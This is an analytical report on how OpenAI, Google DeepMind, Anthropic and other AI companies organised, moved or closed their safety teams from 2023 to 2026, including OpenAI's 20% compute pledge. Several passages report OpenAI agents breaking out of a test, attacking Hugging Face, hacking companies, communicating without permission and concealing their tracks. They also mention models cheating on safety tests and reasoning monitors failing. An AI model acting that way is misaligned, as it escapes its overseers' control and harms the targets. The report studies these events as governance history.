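Dylan Scandinaro, whom OpenAI had recruited from Anthropic, also became head of Preparedness in February. His hiring suggests that at the start of the year OpenAI meant to keep the team, and perhaps to strengthen it, since recruiting a leader from a competitor would be odd if the company already planned to get rid of the team.

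In March The Information reported that Altman had given up direct oversight of safety. Intelligibberish's *Sam Altman Hands Off AI Safety to Build Data Centers* (2026), a second-hand account of that report, says that safety went to Mark Chen, the chief research officer, and security to Greg Brockman, the president. The site is not a strong source. It cites unnamed critics as saying that a "CRO" traditionally manages exposure to losses, which describes a chief risk officer, not a chief research officer.

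Later events suggest, though, that Chen probably did take over safety in the spring. The July memo reorganising the safety teams came from Chen, which fits with them already reporting to him. The same account also mentions that OpenAI had renamed its product organisation "AGI Deployment", and WIRED used that name in July for the division run by Fidji Simo. It is much harder to tell what the safety teams lost, because that depends on how much time Altman had been giving them.

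### July 2026: safety and research merge

Heidecke told staff in the second week of July that he was leaving. According to TNW, he had been head of Safety Systems for two years and had overseen model alignment and the preparedness tests. His job therefore already covered much of the work that OpenAI had divided between teams in 2023. He left after the reorganisation that put the safety teams under Mia Glaese, who was already head of alignment. Saachi Jain, who had previously led safety teams there, became interim head of Safety Systems and reported to Glaese.

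Chen gave two slightly different reasons. In the memo to staff, as quoted by WIRED, Chen said that the faster pace of training and releases had left OpenAI with "bigger coordination challenges around safety today than ever before". In a separate statement to WIRED, Chen said that safety work should have "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches.

Each reason can be checked. If coordination was the problem, safety reviews should now take less time or miss fewer things. If influence was the problem, safety staff should now be able to point to changes they made to a model before its training finished. OpenAI had already made a version of the coordination argument in the framework fifteen months earlier. But coordination can improve even as safety staff lose influence, because a review that never delays anything is easy to coordinate with other work.

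The merger was probably a smaller change than it sounded in the headlines. If Chen had been in charge of safety since March, safety was already part of research. In July OpenAI put another manager between Chen and the head of Safety Systems, and made that manager responsible for research too. Glaese's background in alignment counts in the merger's favour, since she knew the safety work first-hand.

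In the same week, OpenAI released GPT-5.6, its most capable model to date for agentic coding, meaning programming that a model does largely by itself. The company said the model showed worrying forms of misaligned behaviour compared with earlier models. Agarwal also left in July, according to Axios, though it is not clear whether Agarwal still chaired the Safety Advisory Group. Within a month, OpenAI had lost its head of Safety Systems, its chief futurist and the person who had chaired the group in 2025. Axios noted that by August WIRED was describing the reorganisation of the alignment teams as messy.

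### August 2026: does Preparedness still exist?

In mid-August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded Preparedness at the end of July. The reported disbanding came weeks after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI described the change as part of a "streamlining" process (Dent, 2026, *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*). On 18 August a spokesperson told TNW, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The Financial Times had not withdrawn its report when TNW published the denial. TNW acknowledged that it should have asked OpenAI for comment before repeating the report.

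Both sides agree that senior staff now lead the work by subject. OpenAI added that the leaders for its three subjects (cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and AI self-improvement) report to Jain, whom it now called "our head of safety". It had not previously said who oversaw this work. Apparently no one was laid off. Scandinaro, who had run Preparedness for about five months, stayed at the company and now works on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves.

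They disagree about whether those leaders and their staff still amount to a team. The spokesperson's reply, as TNW quoted it, named Jain but nobody whose only job is to run Preparedness, which supports the Financial Times's account. But three groups with a common manager and common rules could reasonably call themselves a team, and many companies would. Knowing whether the groups share a budget, meet regularly and assess each new model together would settle the matter.

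The reporting line may matter more than the name. If the July arrangement still held in August, a subject leader reported to Jain, who reported to Glaese, who presumably reported to Chen, who reports to Altman. A biology specialist who thought a model too dangerous to release would have to convince three managers before reaching the chief executive, and two of them also have research to deliver. The Safety Advisory Group may offer a quicker route, depending on its members.

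The three subjects are the three Tracked Categories of the 2025 framework. The split looks more orderly than the word "disbanded" implies, because someone remained responsible for each danger that OpenAI had agreed to measure. But OpenAI's reply mentioned nobody responsible for models that cheat on safety tests or undermine their own safeguards, which fall under the Research Categories. The alignment teams under Glaese may well cover these problems, since both involve models pursuing the wrong aims.

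Even so, some dangers span more than one leader's area. In the summer's attacks, OpenAI's agents hacked into companies, communicated with each other without permission and tried to cover their tracks, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). The hacking falls under the cybersecurity leader, while the secret communication and the concealment look like alignment problems. A single Preparedness team would have had a natural reason to consider them together. Under the new arrangement, the first person up the reporting line with authority over both seems to be Jain or Glaese.

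### Changes since September

Nothing made public since September seems to have settled the dispute, but several events bear on it. The best evidence for OpenAI's side came on 1 September, when the company announced in *Path to Astra* that its next model had met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, the first OpenAI model to do so. OpenAI had slowed work on the model in early August after finding that it might have critical hacking abilities. The company was therefore still using the framework a month after the alleged disbandment, even to reach an inconvenient conclusion about a major product.

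That conclusion is weaker evidence about the team. As TNW pointed out, OpenAI has not said who made the August decision. The specialists who assessed Astra may have been mostly the same people who would have done so in June, and they may have started the work while Preparedness was clearly intact. The first model developed entirely after July would be a better test.

OpenAI also proposed extending its procedures to an earlier stage. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, the company argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. It was still working on a framework for this and described full safety cases, like those used in aviation, as a goal. If the company adopts such a rule, it will need staff to write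 and check the documents, which would give risk specialists the kind of recurring work that may have helped Preparedness outlast its first head.

Meanwhile OpenAI lost more safety staff. At the start of October it fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment teams. Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. They denied leaking and called the company's reasons pretexts. OpenAI did not disclose the specific grounds to Forlini, who reported the dispute in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). David Robinson, who had previously led transparency work on the safety team, quit at about the same time (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026). None of these four departures closed a team, but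 they affect continuity because OpenAI lost two of the people who knew most about the Hugging Face attack, the summer's worst incident.

In a joint letter, the three former employees worried that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict its work with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI risks. OpenAI has not ended that work so far. On 16 November, it said in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce would examine its models and monitoring on site. Outside assessors can do some of what an internal risk team does, and OpenAI's managers do not decide their promotions. But the assessors depend on OpenAI for access and do not make its release decisions.

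### The sequence in full

| Date | What happened | Where the people or duties went |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI announces Superalignment under Sutskever and Leike | New team |
| October–December 2023 | OpenAI sets up Preparedness under Mądry and publishes its framework | New team |
| May 2024 | OpenAI closes Superalignment after ten months | Research groups; Schulman leads alignment until August |
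| July 2024 | Candela replaces Mądry at Preparedness | Mądry moves to research on reasoning |
| September 2024 | Altman announces Mission Alignment under Achiam | New team |
| October 2024 | Brundage resigns and OpenAI closes AGI Readiness | Economic research goes to Chatterji; Brundage does not specify the rest |
| Late 2024 | Weng leaves Safety Systems | Heidecke takes over |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises the framework; Candela has left Preparedness | Governance goes to the Safety Advisory Group |
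| February 2026 | OpenAI closes Mission Alignment after 16 months and hires Scandinaro to run Preparedness | Seven people join other teams; Achiam becomes chief futurist |
| March 2026 | Altman reportedly gives up direct oversight of safety | Chen |
| July 2026 | Safety teams move under Glaese; Heidecke, Achiam and Agarwal leave | Jain runs Safety Systems |
| End of July 2026 | OpenAI splits Preparedness by subject; whether it disbanded the team is in dispute | Three subject leaders under Jain; Scandinaro studies self-improving AI |
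| September 2026 | OpenAI gives Astra its first Critical rating | Framework still in use |
| October 2026 | OpenAI fires three safety and alignment staff | They leave the company |
| November 2026 | OpenAI names its first embedded outside assessors | Four outside organisations |

### How much one company's history can prove

The sequence of events counts against the simple explanation that OpenAI's risk teams close because they lose their leaders. Superalignment and AGI Readiness did close as their leaders resigned, but Preparedness continued after losing Mądry and then Candela, and OpenAI closed Mission Alignment while Achiam was still there. Even at Superalignment, the departures may have been a symptom of existing problems, because sources told Fortune that managers had been turning down the team's requests for extra compute before Sutskever and Leike left.

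The explanation that prevention gets no credit also fits the events of 2026 badly. Under that explanation, cuts should come in quiet periods, but OpenAI reorganized Preparedness within weeks of the most serious incident in its history. Managers may have planned the change before they knew about the attack, though, and it was not a cut if all the Preparedness staff kept working on the same risks.

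The case for embedding fits these events somewhat better. Biology and cybersecurity had become practical concerns by July 2026, so it made sense to give each its own leader close to the engineers, and OpenAI kept someone working on the more distant subject of self-improving AI. But it moved all the subjects at once, and a company responding to each danger as it matured would probably have moved them one at a time. It is also too early to say whether the specialists now influence releases sooner than they did before.

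Of the three teams of 2023, Safety Systems worked on the most immediate problems, and it is the only one that undisputedly still exists. This is consistent with March's theory of exploration and exploitation, but three teams are a very small sample. Safety Systems also absorbed some of the longer-term work over time, so its survival does not mean that only short-term work survived.

A bigger problem is the lack of a comparison with the rest of the company. By August 2026, twelve executives had left OpenAI that year, including the people in charge of revenue and applications, according to a Business Insider count cited by TNW. OpenAI also closed Sora, its video app, as Altman told staff to concentrate on the main ChatGPT business. One source told Axios that people viewed the departures as an overdue clearing-out of underperforming leaders. We can't show that OpenAI treats risk teams worse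 than other teams without knowing how long its other research and product teams last. If they also tend to last a year or two, Superalignment's ten months look less remarkable.

Press coverage probably distorts the record as well, because reporters cover a team's closure but rarely cover researchers who continue the same project under another manager. The public record therefore includes most of the closures, few of the projects that continued, and very little about people's daily work after they moved. Someone who spent 2025 working on Superalignment's old problems inside a research group would hardly appear in it.

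These changes are not independent cases. Sam Altman led OpenAI throughout, apart from a few days in 2023, and the company was growing quickly and, by 2026, preparing to sell shares. The closures could have resulted from a habit of Altman's or the lasting effects of the attempt to fire him, rather than from a pressure that affects every frontier developer.

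## How other AI companies have placed the same work

Some AI companies with other leaders have kept their risk teams for longer than OpenAI did, as we would expect if OpenAI's closures came from Sam Altman's habits or from the attempt to fire him. Google DeepMind's main group working on existential risk has lasted for years, and Anthropic has announced no closure of a comparable team. But Meta and Microsoft both broke up teams with "responsible" or "ethics" in their names. Those teams mostly dealt with present harms, so they are only a partial comparison.

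### Google DeepMind's safety researchers

DeepMind's AGI Safety and Alignment Team grew out of two earlier alignment teams. *We're hiring! (July 2026)* (Farquhar and Shah, 2026) gives the team's aim as reducing existential risks from AI and names Rohin Shah as its leader. In early 2025, Shah shared the leadership with three colleagues. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, was the executive sponsor, so the team had a senior backer, as Superalignment did in Ilya Sutskever.

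The team's work has moved closer to Google's products. Shah and Farquhar (2026) wrote in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)* that they were now "fully in the midgame" and focused more on getting their methods into production. The team used to avoid problems that were current priorities for Gemini, Google's family of models, because they took a lot of effort and seemed a poor guide to future risks.

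They changed their minds partly because today's models may resemble the systems that will soon speed up AI research, so a method that aligns today's models may also work on those systems. Choices made now may also be hard to reverse in later models. If progress is very fast, a near-future Gemini model could itself be doing the research, and so be the model to align. A newer group, Deep Alignment, picks projects that should generalise to future systems, then works with the Gemini teams to put them into use.

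The interpretability researchers, who study what happens inside a model, made a similar change. They had concentrated on sparse autoencoders, a technique for separating a model's internal activity into parts people can understand, but got mostly negative results on practical tasks. They moved most of their effort to other work. Among other things, they helped Google install probes, small detectors that check Gemini's internal activity for signs of misuse.

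Some of the team's work still has no immediate use. One group spends most of its time on debate, in which AI systems argue with each other so that a weaker judge can supervise stronger systems. Others are preparing for models whose reasoning people can no longer read. A model working on a hard problem now usually has to write out its reasoning, and a monitor can check the text for signs of bad intent. The team wants other controls ready in case that check stops working.

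Google published its Frontier Safety Framework, the counterpart of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, in 2024. At first, Google's safety team did much of the work on it, but by July 2026, according to Shah and Farquhar, a huge number of Google teams shared that work. The safety team still assesses new models, such as Gemini 3 Pro, with partner teams.

This is probably the best public example of absorption going well. Work left the safety team as dangers became practical, and some researchers stayed to study distant ones, whereas OpenAI's split of Preparedness moved every subject at once. But Shah and Farquhar were recruiting that same month, so they had a reason to present the team attractively, and they gave no figures for how the team divides its time between Gemini and debate. If Gemini's share keeps growing, the team could keep its name and members while its original agenda shrinks.

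Shah would probably answer that research doesn't protect anyone unless it is used. In an interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, recorded in December 2025, Shah argued that working out what safety work to do is easier than getting it done amid a frontier company's competing constraints. Shah said the team usually looks three months to five years ahead. Superalignment gave itself four years, so the two teams' horizons were fairly similar.

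Alex Turner, one of the team's researchers, resigned in June 2026 after more than two years. The trigger was Google's agreement to let the US Defense Department use Gemini on classified networks, which Turner had spent months arguing against inside the company. Turner's complaint was about what Google would allow its models to do, so it is not evidence that the safety team lacked staff or compute.

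### Google's councils and responsibility staff

Two internal councils advise Google DeepMind. The lab's *Responsibility & Safety* describes the Responsibility and Safety Council as a longstanding group that reviews research, projects and collaborations against Google's AI Principles, its published rules for developing AI. As of March 2026, its co-chairs were Lila Ibrahim, the chief operating officer, and Helen King, the vice-president for responsibility. Legg leads the AGI Safety Council, which covers extreme risks from powerful future systems. The lab's description doesn't explicitly give either council the power to stop a release.

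Google has repeatedly moved the staff who do more of the day-to-day checking, and in different directions. WIRED reported in January 2024 that the company had split its Responsible Innovation team of about 30 people and transferred 90% of them to trust and safety, the group within the global affairs division that fights abuse of Google's services.

On 18 April 2024 (Reuters, 2024), Google moved a different group, the Responsible AI teams in its research division, to DeepMind. Google wrote in *Building for our AI future* that the aim was to bring them "closer to where the models are built and scaled". Other responsibility teams had recently joined trust and safety, where Google was putting more money into testing.

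Two years later Google moved responsibility staff out of DeepMind. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2026 that a unit of roughly 90 people would move to global affairs, which also runs lobbying and public policy. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) described the transfer as part of a wider reorganisation in early September. It is unclear how many of the 90 had come from Google's research division in 2024.

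This unit does some long-horizon work. It tests Google's models for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and studies the psychological effects of chatbots, according to Shopifreaks' *Google moves DeepMind's 90-person AI responsibility team* (2026), a short summary of the Journal's report. Some members told managers that the move would make them less independent and let them see less of what the Gemini teams were building. Some asked to join research groups staying in DeepMind, but Google turned them down. The company said that bringing its responsibility teams closer together would help them shape safety across its models and products.

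Google justified the 2024 move by citing closeness to the models, and the opposite move in 2026 by citing closeness to other responsibility teams. Both decisions could be right if the work changed in between. Researchers who are still devising a test need to be near the model. Once the test is routine, testers may do better under someone who doesn't have to ship the model, which is roughly the arrangement in the three lines of defence framework.

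Global affairs, though, has to convince governments that Google's products are safe, and a test showing that Gemini could help a weapon-maker would make that harder. A central risk department or an internal auditor would give the testers distance from the Gemini teams without putting them under the people who lobby. The staff's worry about access is also serious, and it is easy to check whether the unit still sees new models early in training.

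### The change at the top of Google DeepMind

On 5 August 2026, three weeks before that report, Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive of Google DeepMind and became its chairman and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reported that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the chief technology officer, took over daily operations as senior vice-president. Kavukcuoglu reports to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and oversees Gemini's development.

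The safety team now works in a lab whose operating head is also responsible for delivering its main product. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) quotes Kavukcuoglu as saying that the mission to build AI responsibly had not changed, that the primary focus was the Gemini roadmap, and that the lab had to act with "absolute intention and velocity". The emphasis is understandable, since Gemini 3.5 Pro was late at the time. As chairman, Hassabis can still argue for longer-term work, but he may have little say in the next compute budget now that he has handed over daily management.

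In *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (2026), three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that Google was partly absorbing the lab, which had once sought legal independence. One called it a small step in a gradual trend. Another said that when something at Google underperforms, the company usually responds with a large reorganisation that also reallocates compute and priorities. If that is right, a risk team at Google can lose resources because a product it had nothing to do with is late. Google denied that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy.

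In September the company launched the DeepMind Institute. *Google, DeepMind launch institute to explore AGI* (Curi, 2026) describes it as a forum for researchers inside and outside Google to work on the biggest questions about AGI. The institute may become a good place to study unfashionable questions, but it doesn't replace a team that can examine an unreleased model.

Staff turnover could matter more to the safety team than any of these changes. Fortune (2026) cited data from the talent-tracking firm Zeki showing that DeepMind hired about twelve people for each one who left in the second quarter of 2023, and about two in the third quarter of 2026. The figures cover all research and advanced engineering staff, so safety researchers may have left at a higher or lower rate. A quarter of those who left in the latest year went to Anthropic.

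### Anthropic

Dario Amodei and other former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021, largely to put safety research at the centre of a company that builds advanced models. Its risk work is divided mainly among alignment researchers, a team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models, and an officer responsible for the company's safety framework.

Jan Leike left OpenAI's Superalignment team in May 2024 and joined Anthropic within weeks to lead alignment research. He said his new team would work on supervising systems that people cannot easily check and on automating alignment research, both close to Superalignment's plan. Part of Superalignment's agenda therefore continued at a competitor after the team closed. John Schulman, who succeeded Leike at OpenAI, also joined Anthropic but left after about six months.

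The Frontier Red Team tests whether models can, for example, help design a biological weapon or break into a computer network. It used to sit with Anthropic's policy staff under Jack Clark, a co-founder. In March 2026 Anthropic combined it with the teams studying economic and societal effects to form the Anthropic Institute, also under Clark. The move looks a little like Google's transfer of its responsibility unit, because both companies run tests for catastrophic abilities from outside the department that builds the models. However, Anthropic kept the team's name and put it in a research institute instead of a lobbying division. This merger under the same leader does not meet this report's definition of absorption unless the institute's other work later replaces the team's own questions.

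Anthropic also has a Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes sure the company follows its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder and the chief science officer, succeeded another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, in the post in October 2024. Under the version of the policy that Anthropic adopted that month, the officer and the chief executive decided together whether a model's safeguards were good enough for the company to go ahead. Employees could report breaches to the officer anonymously, and reports about the officer's own conduct went to the board.

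As chief science officer, Kaplan presumably reports to Amodei, a much shorter route to the top than a subject leader at OpenAI has. The officer also shares in the decision, whereas OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations. But Kaplan helps direct the research that produces the models, which puts him in both the first and second lines of Schuett's scheme. He is as well informed about the models as anyone at the company, but he also has more reason than almost anyone to want them finished.

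There is a good argument that Anthropic, which was founded on safety, will keep this work going. Its founders chose colleagues who shared the concern, several of them still run the company, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust has a say in who sits on the board. Many researchers joined because of the risk work and could easily find jobs elsewhere if Anthropic dropped it, so closing a team would do more harm there than at a company where most staff never cared about it. Low turnover also helps. In Zeki's figures for 2025, Anthropic hired 22 research and engineering staff for each one who left, compared with 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta.

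The same ratio supports the argument that growth will change the company. When a workforce grows that fast, most employees soon are people who didn't know the founders when the company was small, and many of them join to build products that earn money. Managers still have limited compute, and customers want more of it. Public shareholders would be another group interested in the next quarter's results. Anthropic has also loosened parts of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* since 2023, so some of its early promises have already changed.

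A shared belief in safety may weaken the risk work in one respect. March warned that like-minded recruits add little, and researchers who join Anthropic because they trust its approach may be slow to notice when it is wrong.

The evidence so far favors the first argument, because the functions still exist and senior people hold them. But Anthropic has grown quickly for almost its whole commercial life, so how it would treat risk research if it had to make cuts is still unknown.

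### Meta and Microsoft

Meta set up a Responsible Innovation team in 2018 to consider how its products might harm people. The Wall Street Journal reported in September 2022 that the company had disbanded the team, which had about two dozen members, including engineers and people with training in ethics. Meta said that most would do similar work elsewhere in the company but did not guarantee everyone a job.

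A year later Meta broke up another team, Responsible AI, which worked on problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. The Information reported in November 2023 that most of its staff would move to the generative AI products division and others to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible development in their new roles. This is a simple form of embedding, and whether it helped depends on whether those people kept examining harms or just became product engineers.

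Meta then began to automate the reviews. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that software would handle up to 90% of the company's assessments of privacy and other risks. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with any conditions to meet before launch. Meta said that it would automate only low-risk decisions and that people would still examine new or complicated cases.

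That may be a sensible way to save time on routine changes. But a questionnaire can only cover harms its designers have already thought of, and the product team answering it wants to launch. Long-horizon work mostly involves looking for dangers nobody has listed yet. Meta's documents concerned changes to its apps more than the training of its most capable models, so they are weak evidence about how it handles catastrophic risk. Meta published a separate safety framework for that in February 2025, covering cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons.

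The history of Microsoft's Ethics and Society team is better documented because Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting about it. The team helped product designers apply the company's principles for responsible AI. It had about 30 members in 2020, including engineers, designers and philosophers. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of them to other teams, leaving about seven on the team. In March 2023 it eliminated the rest of the team during a company-wide round of 10,000 job cuts.

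At the October meeting, John Montgomery, a corporate vice-president, told the team that senior executives wanted OpenAI's newest models in customers' hands very quickly. He also said that Microsoft was shifting effort from the central team to the product teams. Both reasons could be true. The executives' wish for speed explains the timing, and the second reason is the usual argument for embedding. But the seven people left in the central team had as many products to examine as before, with fewer colleagues to help. Their team was now small enough to cut easily, and Microsoft eliminated their jobs five months later.

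Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI, which sets company-wide rules and handles sensitive cases. It also said that it had increased the number of people doing responsible AI work in product teams. According to former members of Ethics and Society, product staff often didn't know how to apply the office's principles, and the team's job had been to show them. If so, Microsoft kept the people who write the rules but lost some of those who helped product staff apply them, as Meyer and Rowan would expect of a company concerned with appearances. A less cynical explanation is that Microsoft kept the office because it had recurring duties that other departments depended on, as Preparedness did at OpenAI.

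Meta and Microsoft each laid off about 10,000 or more people in the months around these decisions, so the cuts don't prove that managers singled out ethics teams.

### xAI: safety as everyone's job

Elon Musk founded xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, in 2023, and it became part of his rocket company, SpaceX, in February 2026. In January 2026, shortly after users discovered that Grok would produce sexualised images of real people without their consent, CNN reported that three members of xAI's small safety team had left in the preceding weeks.

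In February, former employees told The Verge that xAI's safety organisation was effectively dead and that Musk regarded safety measures as a form of censorship. Musk replied publicly that safety was everybody's job at the company, and that a powerless department that exists to reassure outsiders would be fake. He also said Tesla and SpaceX build safe vehicles without a large separate safety team.

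Musk is partly right, since Meyer and Rowan described powerless departments like the ones he means. But a company without such a department may not have anyone else doing its work. If everyone is responsible, each person may rely on the others, as critics of the three lines of defence warn. The comparison with rockets is also weak, because a faulty rocket, like a neglected pump, eventually fails visibly.

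The former employees' account is limited because they were few and anonymous, and much of their criticism concerned offensive or sexual content that Grok already produced. xAI did publish a risk management framework in August 2025 that covers biological weapons and loss of control. But a company without a strong safety team can write such a document, so outsiders would need to know who carries it out.

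### Safe Superintelligence: a company without a product

A month after leaving OpenAI, Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy. They said in June 2024 that the company's only goal and product would be a safe superintelligent system, and that this would protect its work from short-term commercial pressure. The company had no product team that could borrow its researchers.

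This removes internal competition, but the company still needs investors to pay for computing. It raised $1 billion in September 2024 and more in 2025 from investors expecting a product that might be years away. They can still decline to fund the next round, even if they can't demand a better launch this quarter. Gross left for Meta in mid-2025, and Sutskever became chief executive.

The arrangement also makes it hard to tell risk research from capability research, because a company trying to build superintelligence safely does both, and the same people may work on each. In a November 2025 interview, Sutskever said that there was value in letting the world see powerful AI gradually, and that the plan to go straight to superintelligence might change. If the company starts selling models, it will face the same choices as its competitors, but without having run a risk team alongside a product.

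### Chinese developers

Chinese companies publish more about what they have promised and tested than about who does the work. In December 2024, 17 of them, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu, signed industry safety commitments. Shanghai AI Laboratory, a government-backed research institute, published a framework for severe risks in July 2025 with the consultancy Concordia AI. It covers much the same dangers as the American frameworks, including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control over AI.

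DeepSeek added safety results to the paper on its R1 model that appeared in *Nature* in September 2025. These results mostly concerned harmful answers and attempts to trick the model into giving them. They show that somebody at DeepSeek tests its models, but not whether a separate team does it or whether anyone there works full-time on risks from future systems.

Chinese AI companies may have long-term risk teams even if they don't publish how they are organized. Much of what is known about OpenAI's teams comes from resignations, leaked memos and former employees who spoke to reporters. With fewer such accounts from Chinese companies, it would be harder to tell whether teams there had closed or succeeded.

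### The companies side by side

The dates in the last column matter, because some of these arrangements may have changed since.

| Company | People or bodies concerned | Who is above them | Merged, moved or closed | Latest dated position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, research | AGI Safety and Alignment Team | Lab leadership; Kavukcuoglu reports to Pichai | Framework work spread to many Google teams after 2024 | Active and hiring, July 2026 |
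| Google DeepMind, councils | Responsibility and Safety Council; AGI Safety Council | Senior leaders of the lab run both | No reported closure | Both listed, March 2026 |
| Google, responsibility staff | Unit of about 90, including weapons-risk testers | Global affairs | Some teams joined DeepMind in 2024; this unit leaves in 2026 | Transfer due early September 2026 |
| Anthropic | Alignment research; Frontier Red Team; Responsible Scaling Officer | Co-founders hold the main posts | Red team joined the Anthropic Institute | March 2026 for the institute |
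| Meta | Former responsibility staff; risk reviewers | Product and infrastructure groups; compliance | Closures in 2022 and 2023; automation from 2025 | May 2025 for the reviews |
| Microsoft | Office of Responsible AI; staff in product teams | Company-wide office and product heads | Ethics and Society cut in 2022 and closed in 2023 | Office kept when the team closed, March 2023 |
| xAI | Small safety staff | Musk says everyone is responsible | Three safety staff left around the start of 2026 | February 2026 |
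| Safe Superintelligence | The whole company | Sutskever | One co-founder left in 2025 | November 2025 |
| Chinese developers | Model testers; few teams known by name | Mostly undisclosed | Unknown | September 2025 for DeepSeek's tests |

Ranking these companies would be misleading because they differ in too many ways. Google had large profits from advertising long before it sold AI models, so it can pay for a safety team through a bad year. Anthropic and OpenAI depend far more on income from their models. Safe Superintelligence has no sales to lose. Meta and Microsoft closed their teams during company-wide cuts, when few people at either company were working on catastrophic risk. Anthropic's teams are too new for anyone to know what happens after a founder retires.

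Researchers also move between companies, so when one company closes a team, a competitor may gain the people and their research plan. Anyone who only counted the surviving teams at each company would see the loss and the gain as unrelated results of different management styles, and would miss that one caused the other.

Comparisons within one company avoid some of these problems. In the summer of 2026 Google had two groups working on severe risks, both under the same chief executive and both dealing with the same late product. It moved the responsibility unit to global affairs, while Shah's team was working more closely with the Gemini engineers. The groups differ in their tasks as well as their positions, so the comparison is far from perfect. But if the weapons-risk testers now see new models later than they used to, and the safety researchers see them earlier, the groups' positions are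 a more likely explanation than anything about Google as a whole.

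## Counting compute, staff and output

No frontier developer seems to publish how many chips and people each of its risk teams had in each quarter, although these figures would make much of the argument about absorption easy to settle. The public record consists of one famous pledge, some estimates by former employees and journalists, several counts of research papers, and a set of grades from a non-profit.

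### The 20% pledge

OpenAI worded its compute pledge in two ways in *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023). It first said it was "dedicating 20% of the compute we've secured to date to this effort". Further down, it said it would dedicate that compute "over the next four years" to solving "the problem of superintelligence alignment", and that it expected many teams to contribute.

The phrase "secured to date" limits the pledge to compute that OpenAI already had or had arranged to get by July 2023, which excludes anything it bought later. The longer version also commits the compute to a problem rather than a team, so alignment work elsewhere in the company could count. Few people read it so closely. The South China Morning Post reported that the project would use a fifth of OpenAI's compute. AIwire's *OpenAI Launches Alignment Initiative Aimed at Mitigating ‘Superintelligent’ AI* (2023)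 quotes a Twitter post by Jan Leike, the team's co-leader, saying that "20% of compute is not a small amount".

Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, spoke to about six people familiar with the team's work. One said that OpenAI never explained how to calculate the 20%, so the team did not know whether it meant 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1% or 2% a year for three years and most of the compute in the fourth. All of the sources said the team drew on the ordinary quarterly budget and never received anything close to 20% of the July 2023 compute. According to the sources, Bob McGrew, the vice-president of research, told the team when its requests for flex compute were refused, and Mira Murati was among those who made these decisions.

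The team had about 25 members when OpenAI closed it. It had published some research, including experiments, published in December 2023, in which a weaker model supervised a stronger one. One source said the shortage of compute had held back its more ambitious ideas.

OpenAI did not respond to Kahn. It also did not immediately respond to Quartz, which repeated the report, and it seems never to have published its own figures. A few days earlier, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman had answered Leike's public criticism by describing an approach based on rigorous testing of models under development. The parts of their post that Kahn quoted do not address the pledge.

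Six people gave the same account, which is fairly good evidence, although they were anonymous and OpenAI had just closed the team. Some feared losing their equity, which gave them more reason to keep quiet than to exaggerate. A New Yorker report from April 2026 also supports their account. According to Tech Brew, it put the team's share of compute at around 1% to 2%, on the company's oldest hardware.

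Five sources said the shortage got worse after the attempt to fire Altman in November 2023, while another said it had existed from the start. If that source is right, this team never had the resources that such teams are usually thought to lose slowly.

### What a fifth of the compute can become

An invented example shows how much the wording matters. Suppose a company's chips can do 100 units of computing in 2023, and its capacity triples every year, to 300, 900 and 2,700 units. A fifth of the 2023 capacity is 20 units, or 5 units a year when spread evenly over four years. That is 5% of the company's compute in the first year, 1.7% in the second, 0.6% in the third and 0.2% in the fourth.

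The table compares this with the other readings and with a pledge set as a share of current compute. The percentages are shares of all the compute the company has in that year.

| Meaning of the pledge | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Total units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the 2023 stock each year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 80 |
| 5% of the 2023 stock each year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 20 |
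| 2% of the 2023 stock for three years, then 14% | 2% | 0.7% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 20 |
| 20% of current compute each year | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 800 |

The most generous meaning provides 40 times as much compute as the least generous, and a company could describe either of them as "20%".

This makes it harder to say that OpenAI broke its promise. If The New Yorker's figure of 1% to 2% refers to the company's total compute at the time, it is roughly what the team would have received in its first year under the back-loaded reading. The four years also run until July 2027. OpenAI has grown so much that its alignment researchers may already have used more than a fifth of the 2023 stock of compute, in which case the company has kept its pledge to alignment research, though not to the team. But a pledge does not protect the team if OpenAI can keep it while giving the team 1%, and OpenAI let people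 believe it had promised much more.

A share of current compute would grow with the company, but safety researchers might not have enough good experiments to use it all. In the example, they would receive 540 units in the fourth year, more than five times what the whole company had in 2023. The company would also have to decide whether to count chips that serve customers in the total. A share of research compute, measured every quarter and reported to the board, would probably be more practical.

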